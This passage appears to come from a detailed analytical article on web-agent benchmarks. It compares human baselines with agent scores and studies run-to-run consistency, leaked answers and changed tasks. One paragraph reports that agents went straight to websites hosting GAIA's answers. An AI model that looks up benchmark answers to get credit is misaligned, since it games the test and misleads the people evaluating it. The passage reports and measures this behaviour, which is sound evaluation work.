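The totals in the table don't show how often the two attempts had the same outcome. With a net gain of six tasks, people may have fixed a few failures and repeated every other outcome, or fixed many failures and then failed almost as many tasks that they had completed the first time. Given the published figures, the outcomes could match on anywhere from 80 to 132 of the 140 normal tasks. This corresponds to a consistency between 0.14 and 0.89 under the formula that links agreement to consistency, a range too wide to be useful. Yin and colleagues have released a record of every attempt, so other researchers could count the matches.

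### Who improved on the second attempt

The averages conceal large differences between the four participants. Yin and colleagues give a success rate for each person, and each rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 35:

| Participant | Normal, cold | Normal, warm | Altered, cold | Altered, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 31 | 30 | 24 | 25 |
| A2 | 29 | 29 | 26 | 25 |
| A3 | 26 | 28 | 22 | 28 |
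| A4 | 21 | 26 | 21 | 27 |

The entire improvement came from A3 and A4, who together completed 90 tasks on the cold attempt and 109 on the warm one. A1 and A2 completed 110 of their 140 tasks on the cold attempt and 109 on the warm one. Some of A3 and A4's gain is to be expected by chance, since people who do badly on a first test tend to do better on a second. But a gain of 19 tasks is large, and they may have been less familiar with this kind of website and so had more to learn from a first look.

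A1 completed one fewer normal task on the warm attempt than on the cold one, and A2 completed one fewer altered task. So at least two tasks, and possibly many more, went from success to failure within minutes, even with practice.

At the first attempt on normal websites, success ranged from 60% (A4) to 89% (A1). With 35 tasks each, four equally able people would typically differ from their average by about 7 points through luck. These four differed by about 12, which suggests that their underlying success rates had a standard deviation of around 10 points. The earlier illustration of how much five students could affect WebArena's human score assumed the same value. Four people are too few for a reliable estimate, and some of the spread may come from the tasks, because each person had a different set. Even so, a baseline from A4 alone would have placed people below three of the six agents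 on normal websites, and one from A1 alone would have placed them well above all six.

### When two people do the same task

Yin and colleagues also had four more people repeat a small part of the study, covering 35 combinations of a task and a condition (normal or altered). Each person again made a cold and a warm attempt. The new person's warm result matched the original participant's on 24 of the 35 combinations (68.6%).

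The observed agreement, 24 of 35, is about one more than we would expect by chance. People succeeded in 77.9% of all the original warm attempts. If two people's results were unrelated and each succeeded at that rate, both would succeed with a probability of 0.779², or 0.606, and both would fail with a probability of 0.221², or 0.049. They would then agree about 66% of the time, or in about 23 of 35 cases.

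Taken at face value, this means that one person's success or failure on a task is almost no help in predicting another's. If some of the tasks had been hard for everyone and the rest easy for everyone, the two people's results would nearly always have matched. The outcome seems to depend on who attempts the task, how well it suits them, and whether they happen to make a mistake.

The sample is far too small to be conclusive. The 95% interval for the agreement is about 53% to 84%, and agreement at the upper end would mean that tasks differ a good deal in ways that affect everyone. The estimate of chance agreement is also approximate, because the new participants may have had a different success rate. If theirs was 70%, chance agreement would be 61%.

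Problems with the tasks may explain some disagreements. The two people disagreed on 11 of the 35 combinations, and the researchers sent the same number for further review. They had designed the comparison partly to find ambiguous instructions and unstable alterations. In six cases, the second person found a shorter valid route than the first, although the second group typically needed about 1.6 times as many browser events.

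### Several people with one attempt each

In other benchmarks, different people attempted the same task once each. The results can't show how consistent a person is, but they aren't affected by practice on the task, and they show how much a human score depends on who took part.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) is a benchmark of long searches, such as finding several pieces of furniture that fit a list of requirements and a budget. Seven people took part in its human study, and three different people attempted each of 30 tasks. They succeeded in 54% of their attempts, and at least one of the three succeeded on 25 of the 30 tasks (83%).

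If everyone had failed the same tasks, the second figure would also have been 54%. If each attempt had had an independent 54% chance of success, it would have been 90%. The result is much closer to 90%, so most tasks that one person failed were possible for another. The figures also imply that all three people succeeded on at most 12 of the 30 tasks. One person's failure on such a task is therefore weak evidence that it is too hard for people, and one success is weak evidence that people can do it reliably.

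The most common human error was including something that violated one of the task's conditions. One participant listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American institution. Errors of this kind vary from person to person, but all three people failed some tasks. One of these involved finding news articles under a set of subtle conditions, and most of the agents did better on it.

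Having three people attempt a task is better than having one only if somebody can tell which of them is right. A user given three conflicting lists of furniture, for example, would still have to work out which to trust.

In *WebGames*, Thomas, Chan and colleagues (2025) had 20 people recruited through the website Prolific attempt the same set of more than 50 short browser challenges, such as dragging sliders or solving a puzzle. Participants took about 80 minutes and completed 95.7% of the challenges on average, and several completed all of them. The best agent built on a general-purpose model used GPT-4o and completed 41.2%.

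Thomas and colleagues report only the average, with an uncertainty of 0.6 points. The standard formula gives that figure for about 1,000 independent attempts, but only 20 people made them. Differences between people probably add little uncertainty, since the challenges were meant to be easy for people and most participants scored close to the maximum.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the largest difference between one person's results and those of several people. Its questions require filling in a large table of facts. Ten people did two questions each, with unlimited time and any tools they liked, including AI assistants, and succeeded on 20% of the questions. According to the abstract, several people who check each other's work can reach nearly 100%.

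The measured success rate of 20% is 4 of 20 questions, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 44%. The rate is low mainly because one wrong or missing entry fails the whole table. If errors were independent, a person who got each entry right 99.9% of the time would complete only 37% of 1,000-entry tables without an error (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The participants were less accurate, with an average score of 82.4% for individual entries, so many of their tables had substantial gaps.

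The figure of nearly 100% has a weaker basis. Wong and colleagues report no separate experiment in which groups of people took the test. They do describe how several annotators searched, revised and checked each other's work to produce the answer key. A group that follows the same procedure will naturally agree with that key, much as Mind2Web's workers would score 100% against their own recordings. The figure shows that careful teamwork can produce a complete table, but it isn't a second human baseline comparable to the 20%.

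Having a second person check the work may still help a great deal. In the example of 1,000 entries, a colleague who caught nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise the share of perfect tables from 37% to 90%. Trying again is less effective because each attempt brings new mistakes. Wong and colleagues ran an agent 128 times on each question, and it produced a perfect table at least once for fewer than 20% of the questions.

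WideSearch also had 30 people work on 100 of its questions, two people per question, to measure how much effort the questions took. An average question took 2.3 hours and 44 web pages. To set a high standard of comparison, WideSearch kept only the data from the more accurate person in each pair. That removed what could have been some of the best evidence on how far two people's results differ on a long search.

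## How consistent are web agents from run to run?

An agent that attempts the same GAIA question twice succeeds once and fails once about 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the agent. Rabanser and colleagues estimated this by running 15 models through all of GAIA's tasks several times each. The newest agents answer many more questions correctly than agents from 2024, but they are not always more consistent.

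### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random using those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If an agent is choosing between two search terms with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, the probabilities become 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the likelier term.

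In practice, an agent's runs differ even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Providers process many users' requests together, and how busy the server is can affect that order. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and runs still differed.

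The model can also change between runs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), who tested many agents with the same software for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers switch to a different version of a model under the same name without notice. Two runs a month apart may therefore test different models.

On web tasks, runs also differ because search engines reorder their results, pages change, and websites limit how many requests they accept. The experiments in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gave an agent 120 seconds per question and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a slow server could turn a success into a failure.

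An agent on the live web may find the benchmark's answers. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the study by Rabanser and colleagues, reports many cases of agents going straight to a website that hosted GAIA's answers. An agent looks erratic if it does this in only some runs, but both capable and consistent if it does it every time. The researchers blocked the common copies and closed two other leaks before producing their final results.

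Small differences matter because each choice affects the next. If each choice had a 2% chance of differing from the previous run, two runs would take the same route 82% of the time over 10 choices (0.98¹⁰), but only 36% of the time over 50. Different routes often lead to the same answer, but an agent that interprets the question differently at the start may spend the whole attempt looking for the wrong thing.

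### How the 15 models were tested

Rabanser and colleagues chose models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They planned five runs per model and measured the four parts of reliability as follows:

- *Consistency:* whether repeated attempts had the same outcome, involved similar actions and used similar amounts of time and money.
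- *Robustness:* how much accuracy fell when the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data.
- *Predictability:* how well the agent's confidence, which it rated from 0 to 100 after each task, matched its results.
- *Safety:* how often the agent broke rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm this could do. A language model made these judgments.

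The overall reliability score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because a rare disaster would barely affect an average.

### How often a success repeats

On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the outcome consistency of the 15 agents ranges from 0.58 to 0.84. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an early version of the study, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The formula in that version mistakenly gave a task no credit unless every attempt had the same outcome, so the two ranges aren't comparable.

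An agent that always fails counts as consistent, so even a high corrected score doesn't mean that an agent is accurate. The least accurate agent answered 12.9% of the questions correctly but shares the top score of 0.84 with three agents that answered between 68.5% and 79.2% correctly.

Someone who relies on an agent may care more about how likely it is to repeat a correct answer. The accuracy m and the consistency C, corrected for the small number of runs, determine this probability. The chance that two attempts at a question both succeed is (C + 4m − 1)/4, and dividing this by m gives the chance that a success repeats. The table applies the formula to the least accurate agent and five others, using figures from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

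| Agent's model | Released | Accuracy on GAIA | Published consistency | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 94% |
| Least accurate agent | – | 12.9% | 0.84 | 61% |

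The last column assumes five runs, but some of the published percentages fit three runs better. For example, GPT-5.5's 79.5% on τ-bench could be 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs) rounds to 79.5%. With three runs, the values in the last column would be 1 to 8 points lower, and their order would not change.

Google's agents became more accurate and more dependable in about a year. GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the next attempt it would give a wrong answer to about one in five of the questions it had answered correctly.

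Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability on GAIA barely improved over 24 months, and they found GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. Their definition of consistency accounts for some of this. When an agent goes from always failing a question to answering it correctly 70% of the time, its consistency on that question falls from 1 to 0.16, even though it has become more useful. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task, but it may also be partly because smaller models fail more questions every time, which counts as consistent.

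The formula isn't the only reason for the lack of progress, because GPT-5.5's overall consistency was 0.61 on GAIA but 0.84 on τ-bench, where reliability improved moderately across the models. τ-bench's airline agents have a short list of tools and a database that changes only when they change it. GAIA's agents have to use the open web, which may be why they vary more.

### The same kinds of action in a different order

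Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions that agents took from run to run. On GAIA, every agent was more consistent in how often it took each type of action (scores of 0.71 to 0.90) than in the order of its actions (0.53 to 0.79). The researchers call this pattern "what but not when" and attribute it to unstable planning.

Part of the gap is built into the measures, because two runs that take the same steps in the same order always match in proportions, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose an agent searches, opens a page, searches again and opens another page, and in the next run does both searches first. The first measure gives 1 because the proportions are identical. The second gives 0.5 because turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits.

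The overall consistency score gives the agent's route and its use of resources as much weight as the outcome, although the order of two searches rarely matters to someone who wants a fact. Gemini 3.5 Flash ties for the highest outcome consistency at 0.84, but its overall consistency is 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that varied routes can be useful and suggest leaving route consistency out of the score where it doesn't matter.

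Variation in cost is a practical problem even when the answer is right. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for resource consistency on GAIA, which under the score's formula means that quantities such as cost and time have a typical spread of about half their average.

### Whether agents know which answers are wrong

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could point out its doubtful answers. Its ability to do so depends on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, so answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. An agent that is right 79% of the time and always reports 79% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help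 a user decide which answers to check.

Newer agents are generally better calibrated, but their discrimination on GAIA has not improved noticeably. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence is therefore closer to its overall accuracy but less useful for telling which answers are wrong.

Mistakes in the benchmark may exaggerate the decline. If GAIA's stored answer to a question is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. Such questions make up a larger share of an accurate agent's failures, because it has fewer real failures. On τ-bench, predictability improved for nearly every agent when Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 flawed tasks.

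Rewording a question could also lower an agent's accuracy. When GPT-4o rewrote GAIA's questions in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations, one agent kept only 66% of its original accuracy, while another lost none. Faulty tools and altered data formats made little difference to most agents.

### How far the results generalise

Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold might have given different results. Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.1 High (August 2025)* page lists the model at 68.48% on GAIA with one scaffold and 25.45% with another. Because accuracy can differ that much between scaffolds, it is risky to treat a consistency score as a property of the model alone.

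The temperature setting also limits the comparison. A temperature of zero removes a major source of randomness, so agents that need a higher temperature for their best accuracy may be less consistent in real use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users choose the temperature, so they ran at their providers' default settings. Most of the study's models from 2024 ran at zero but several of the newer ones did not, which may have hidden some improvement in consistency over time.

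Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately, against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from that point and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they think reliability would remain a separate concern until accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last. They concede that a straight-line projection of recent progress would bring agents to full reliability within three years, but they consider that projection unrealistic.

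The objection gets stronger even before accuracy reaches 100%, because an agent's consistency must be at least 0.36 if its accuracy is 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. How accurate an agent needs to be depends on its use. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to be as reliable if a person reviews its work, as programmers do with coding assistants. Review works less well for web research, because a user who doesn't know the answer may not notice that it is wrong.

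### Sixty-four runs of GAIA

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured variation more precisely by running GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 GAIA questions. It reports the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions. Readers can also use the published figures to calculate outcome consistency, which is 1 minus four times the average variance between attempts at the same question.

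| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.69 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.78 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.76 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.74 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.83 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.62 |

On Level 3 the two measures give opposite results. GPT-4o failed nearly all of these questions nearly every time, so its outcomes were consistent. But its success rate hardly varied between questions, so most of the small variance in its outcomes was random. A report that gives only one of these measures could therefore present either model as the steadier one.

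Across all three levels, accuracy rose from about 20% to 55%, while outcome consistency stayed at about 0.74. The chance that a success repeats rose from 69% to 88%. As with the Princeton agents, accuracy can rise a great deal without any gain in outcome consistency, but users who get a correct answer are more likely to get one again.

The paper recommends trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises, which is too strict. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of combining facts from several documents, GPT-4o with search scored 64% with an intraclass correlation of 0.735, while GPT-5 with search scored 77% with a correlation of 0.496. With 3,200 attempts per model, luck can't explain the gap in accuracy, so GPT-5 was better on those questions even though it was less predictable.

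Some of the variation in such studies comes from runs in which the agent never made a genuine attempt, such as those cut off by a timeout. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* first measures how often this happens, then measures variation among the genuine attempts. For web agents, this would help distinguish the effects of slow servers from those of erratic searching.

### How many runs a ranking needs

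The number of runs depends on how close the agents are and how many tasks the benchmark has. GPT-5's variation on GAIA gives a single run of 165 questions a standard error of about 2.0 points, even though the questions stay the same. If two agents both vary this much, researchers would need the following number of runs for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference:

| True gap between the agents | Runs per agent |
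|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 3 points | 7 |
| 2 points | 16 |
| 1 point | 63 |

Larger benchmarks need fewer runs for the same precision. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a single run has a standard error of at most 1.4 points, which occurs when an agent has a 50% chance on every question. For Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, the maximum is 2.9 points.

These numbers concern which agent does better on a fixed set of questions. To find out which would do better on other, similar questions, researchers also need a large enough sample of questions. The variance of an average score is B/n + W/(nT), where B is the variance between questions, W is the variance between runs of the same question, n is the number of questions and T is the number of runs per question. More runs shrink only the second term. After 64 runs on 50 FRAMES questions, the 95% interval for GPT-5 was still 69%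 to 86%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* therefore advises using every available question before adding runs.

The same paper found that the intraclass correlation stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on Levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on Level 3. These run counts are for measuring consistency, not for ranking agents, and are probably higher than necessary. With few runs, luck makes questions look more different than they are, and the paper's formula doesn't subtract this effect. The bias explains most of the fall in GPT-4o's Level 3 correlation from 0.428 after two runs to 0.304 after 64, so a standard correction would give a usable average with fewer runs.

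Cost helps explain why many developers stop at one run. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, covering many combinations of nine models, nine benchmarks and different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.1's two GAIA scores are exactly 113 and 42 out of 165, which suggests one run each. The better-scoring run cost $562, so 63 such runs would have cost about $35,000, almost as much as the whole project.

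Some leaderboards, however, are starting to account for variation between runs. According to a notice on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the team has paused adding new models to the leaderboard to work on measuring reliability. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists the number of runs for each agent and a margin of uncertainty for each task category. GPT-5's search score, for example, is 79.6 ± 1.8 over three runs. Three runs are enough to reveal large differences between agents but not to separate agents with similar scores.

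### High scores that hide inconsistency

An agent with a nearly perfect score can still be noticeably inconsistent. If it has a 97% chance of success on every task, five independent attempts at a task will all succeed only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). A score of 97% on one run of a browsing benchmark could come from this agent or from one that always completes the same 97% of the tasks. Some agents also lose accuracy when a question is reworded, so changing the wording between attempts could lower the 86% further.

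### Are agents less consistent than people?

None of these studies of agents had people repeat the same tasks under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues mention GAIA's human accuracy of more than 90% as context for the agents' reliability, but that figure comes from single attempts by different people. Researchers have therefore seldom tested directly whether agents are less consistent than people. The BreakingWeb experiment did have people repeat tasks, but readers can infer almost nothing about their consistency from its published totals.

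GAIA's human score allows a rough comparison of people and agents, because a success rate of 92% implies a consistency of at least 0.71. After correction for the number of runs, nine of the 15 Princeton agents fall below 0.71, including GPT-5.5 at about 0.50. If the 92% is accurate for these 165 questions, people are more consistent than those nine agents.

The comparison is inconclusive for the other six. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a corrected consistency of about 0.80, while people's could be anywhere from 0.71 to 1. People answer more of GAIA's questions correctly than this agent does, but only repeated attempts by the same people could show whether they are also more consistent.

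## Does an agent that beats the human score browse better than people?

An agent that beats the human score does not necessarily browse better than people. By late 2026, agents were far ahead of the human score on BrowseComp, close to it on WebArena and behind it on GAIA. WebArena Verified and Online-Mind2Web appear to have no human success rate to compare against. Even on BrowseComp, the agents and the people worked under very different conditions.

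### Where agents stood in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 91.5% on BrowseComp. Its comparison tables don't include WebArena, GAIA or Online-Mind2Web. An earlier launch post from March, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, reports 67.3% on WebArena Verified and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web.

In late May 2026, the top entry on Steel's leaderboard for the original WebArena was WebTactix, an agent running on DeepSeek V3.2. WebTactix's developers report that it completed 594 of the 812 tasks. On GAIA, the most accurate agent in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

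| Benchmark | Agent score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 74.3% on all 812 tasks (WebTactix, by May 2026) | 78.2% on 170 tasks (2023) |
| WebArena Verified | 67.3% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | None |
| GAIA | 79.2% on 165 questions (Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2026) | 92% (2023) |
| BrowseComp | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 25.3%, with about two hours per question (2025) |
| Online-Mind2Web | 92.8% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | None |

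GPT-5.4's scores on two tests of browser use, Online-Mind2Web and WebArena Verified, differ by more than 25 points, so a single score can't measure how well a model browses. Part of that gap may come from the marking, because Online-Mind2Web's automatic judge disagrees with people on about 14% of attempts, while WebArena Verified requires an exact answer format.

On GAIA, people are still about 13 points ahead of agents. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because wrong reference answers lowered agents' scores but hardly affected the human score.

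### What claims of human-level performance rest on

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4 had reached 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The post gives the two browser scores immediately afterwards and compares them only with OpenAI's own earlier systems. News coverage such as heise online's *GPT-5.4* repeated the 72.4% and correctly said it was for desktop control. But a reader who skims could easily conclude that GPT-5.4 had beaten people at browsing the web.

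OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra "state-of-the-art" on browsing, which compares it with other models. OpenAI's table lists 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post quotes one comparison with people, by Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who says the model is "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He is referring to ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a model works out unfamiliar environments, not how well it uses websites.

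Oyamada and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a web agent and people. Their agent scored 80.4% on WebArena tasks on which students had scored 78.2%.

Claims that agents are worse than people can have an equally weak basis. Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) wrote in *WebATLAS* that web agents "fall far short of human-level reliability" on long tasks. Agents did succeed less often than people at the time, but the human scores came from single attempts, so nobody had measured how reliably people complete such tasks.

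### Time, effort and money

People gave up on 888 of the 1,255 BrowseComp questions they attempted. A longer time limit would have raised their score, but to match GPT-6 Astra's 91.5%, they would have needed to answer about 94% of the abandoned questions correctly. It is hard to believe that more time would have helped that much.

When Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) timed OpenAI's Operator agent on live websites in *Emergence WebVoyager*, it also generally took longer on tasks it failed. Its times ranged from 29 seconds to about 23 minutes per task. A fair comparison would either give people and agents the same time limit or show how the success rate of each rises with time.

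Motivation is harder to equalise. Half of the WebArena students' failures were small mistakes such as leaving out part of an answer, and better pay or higher stakes might have prevented some of them. Reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much work they do before answering. OpenAI published each model's best score across effort settings, while the human scores reflect however hard the participants happened to try.

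Picking the best of several runs also inflates a score slightly through luck. If a model had four equally good effort settings and OpenAI ran each one once, the best of the four scores would on average be about one standard error too high. For a score of 91.5% on BrowseComp, that is at most 0.8 points, which is trivial next to a 66-point lead over people but as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.

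The computing budget can be large too. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the tasks on Browser Use's own browsing benchmark. The 100 tasks cost $580.87, or about $5.81 each. At the $10 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their participants, $5.81 would pay for about 35 minutes of a person's time. The WebArena students took only 110 seconds per task, although their tasks were different.

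Spending more doesn't always help much. For Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks, Princeton's *Browser Use* page lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 40.0% for $1,577 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 39.3% for $1,152, a difference of two tasks for an extra $425.

### Practice on the test websites

WebATLAS, the agent built by Cheng and colleagues, explores WebArena's websites before it attempts the test tasks. Several simple agents explore each site, and a language model summarises what each action did and records site-specific rules, such as the date format that a form accepts. The exploring agents are not rewarded for completing test tasks, so WebATLAS gets practice with the websites but not with the tasks themselves.

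Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks selected from WebArena. Their starting agent completed 47.9% of the tasks, and 57.4% when given summaries from the exploration. Giving it the raw page code from the exploration instead lowered its score to 44.8%, so the exploration helped only once its results were short enough for the agent to use. The full system, which also plans ahead, reached 63.0%. With so few tasks, the 9.5-point gain from the summaries is uncertain by several points either way.

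The students who produced WebArena's human score may have used similar shops and forums for years, but they had no comparable chance to explore WebArena's copies beforehand. In the BreakingWeb experiment, people gained 4 to 9 points on an immediate second attempt, though some of that gain came from knowing the task, not just the site. Still, comparing an agent that has explored a website with a person who is seeing it for the first time favours the agent. For back-office software that an employee uses every day, it would be fairer to compare the agent with a person who has practised.

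### Several agents against one person

A table by R&D World (2026), which credits Anthropic's system card, shows that Claude Mythos 5 answered 88.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly as a single agent and 93.3% as a group of agents working together. The group therefore failed on about 44% fewer questions. It also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra did three months later, so which company has the best browsing model depends on whether group scores count.

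Google's Project Mariner gained a similar amount from tree search, a method in which the agent explores several possible sequences of actions before choosing one. Akkil and colleagues list its score on WebVoyager, the benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, as 83.5% without tree search and 90.5% with it.

The best BrowseComp agents now work in teams, so the natural comparison is with teams of people, but the human score comes from individuals. In *Mind2Web 2*, 54% of individual human attempts succeeded, while at least one of three people succeeded on 83% of the tasks, though a team would also have to recognise which answer was right.

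OpenAI quotes a customer that tested GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property tax and homeowners' association websites. The customer reported that GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95% of them at the first attempt and on 100% within three attempts. The 100% figure is useful to a company that can detect a failure and try again, but only the 95% figure would be comparable with a human score from single attempts.

### How much the search tool matters

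BrowseComp agents search the live web, usually through a commercial search service, so one agent may beat another because it has a better model or a better search engine. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus to separate these two causes. It has 830 BrowseComp questions, and every agent searches the same fixed collection of 100,195 web documents.

To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the questions with their answers and had it find supporting web pages. Student annotators then checked that the pages supported every clue, and searched for more pages when they didn't. To make the search harder, the researchers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones, and added pages that Google returned for those. The average question has about 6 supporting documents and 76 misleading ones.

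Chen and colleagues then tested the same models with different *retrievers*, the programs that pick documents for a query. BM25 is a long-established method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. Qwen3-Embed-8B uses a language model to match texts by meaning, even if their words differ. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of the five top-ranked documents.

| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embed-8B | Gain in points |
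|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 |

With a better retriever and no change to the model, GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% to 70.1%, and its average number of searches per question fell slightly, from 23.2 to 21.7. o3 with the better retriever beat GPT-5 with the worse one. The other four models all more than doubled their scores.

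The results show that a BrowseComp score measures the whole system, including its search engine. People's scores must also depend partly on their search tools. A person with a search engine that only matched words would presumably find fewer answers, and one with a better search tool might find more. Nobody appears to have given people and agents the same retrievers, so it is unknown how large this effect is for people.

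GPT-5's 70.1% on BrowseComp-Plus isn't comparable with the human score of 25%. The trainers searched the whole web, while BrowseComp-Plus guarantees that the evidence is among about 100,000 documents. It also leaves out questions for which o3 and the annotators couldn't assemble the evidence. A later version addresses the first problem by applying the questions to a collection of about 553 million documents that other researchers built independently of the benchmark, according to *CORE* (2026), a paper on AI search methods.

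### Answers that have leaked online

BrowseComp's human trainers attempted the questions before the benchmark was public, but agents now attempt them after people have discussed and copied them online for more than a year. An agent might find the answer on a page about the benchmark, as Princeton researchers caught agents doing on GAIA, or a model might have memorised it during training.

GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% on BrowseComp, compared with 65.8% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI stops its models from visiting websites known to contain benchmark answers, and it blocked a longer list of sites for GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.2 had benefited from leaks that the longer list now blocks, the true improvement would be larger than 17 points. OpenAI warns that the scores also reflect changes in its search system and the "state of the internet". Blocking sites can't prevent leaks that OpenAI doesn't know about or stop a model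 from using answers it has memorised.

Leaks would have to be very widespread to explain the lead over people. An agent that answered every leaked question correctly and did no better than people on the rest would need leaked answers to about 89% of the questions to reach 91.5%. If only a third of the answers had leaked and the agent got all of those questions right, its success rate on the rest would still be about 87%. Leaks could easily change the order of the top models, but they probably don't account for most of the gap between agents and people.

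A fixed collection like BrowseComp-Plus prevents an agent from finding an answer posted after the collection was built, but it can't rule out memorised answers. That requires new questions, which is one reason *LiveBrowseComp* uses questions about facts from the previous 90 days.

### When the websites change after the human test

A human score reflects the test as it was when people took it. On live websites, the test can change even if the instructions stay the same. Yuan and colleagues cite *WebCanvas*'s finding that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks had expired within a year. If people had originally completed 90% of those tasks, and the expired tasks were as hard as the rest on average, people could complete at most about 79% a year later. Comparing a new agent's score with the original 90% would put the agent at a disadvantage.

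At 12% a year, about 23% of tasks would expire in two years. Xue and colleagues found a much higher figure, nearly half, partly because they included tasks that people could still do but whose recorded steps no longer worked.

Developers usually repair or remove expired tasks, but in different ways. Akkil and colleagues had two people examine all 643 tasks in WebVoyager and found more than 75 with fixed dates, such as a hotel search for January 2024. One team added eight months to the dates, while many others didn't explain what they did. The choice affects difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month.

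Teams have also changed the tasks in ways that help their agents. The company Skyvern replaced a request for a five-star cookie recipe with one for a recipe rated at least 4.5 stars. Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as "impossible" and reported 89% on the remaining 588. Akkil and colleagues found that many of the dropped tasks were merely difficult. If its agent had failed all 55, its score on the full benchmark would have been about 81%. Browser Use also had people correct the automatic judge when it wrongly marked a run as a failure, but not when it wrongly marked one as a success, which could only raise the score.

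Akkil and colleagues produced a revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, with 535 tasks and a common set of rules:

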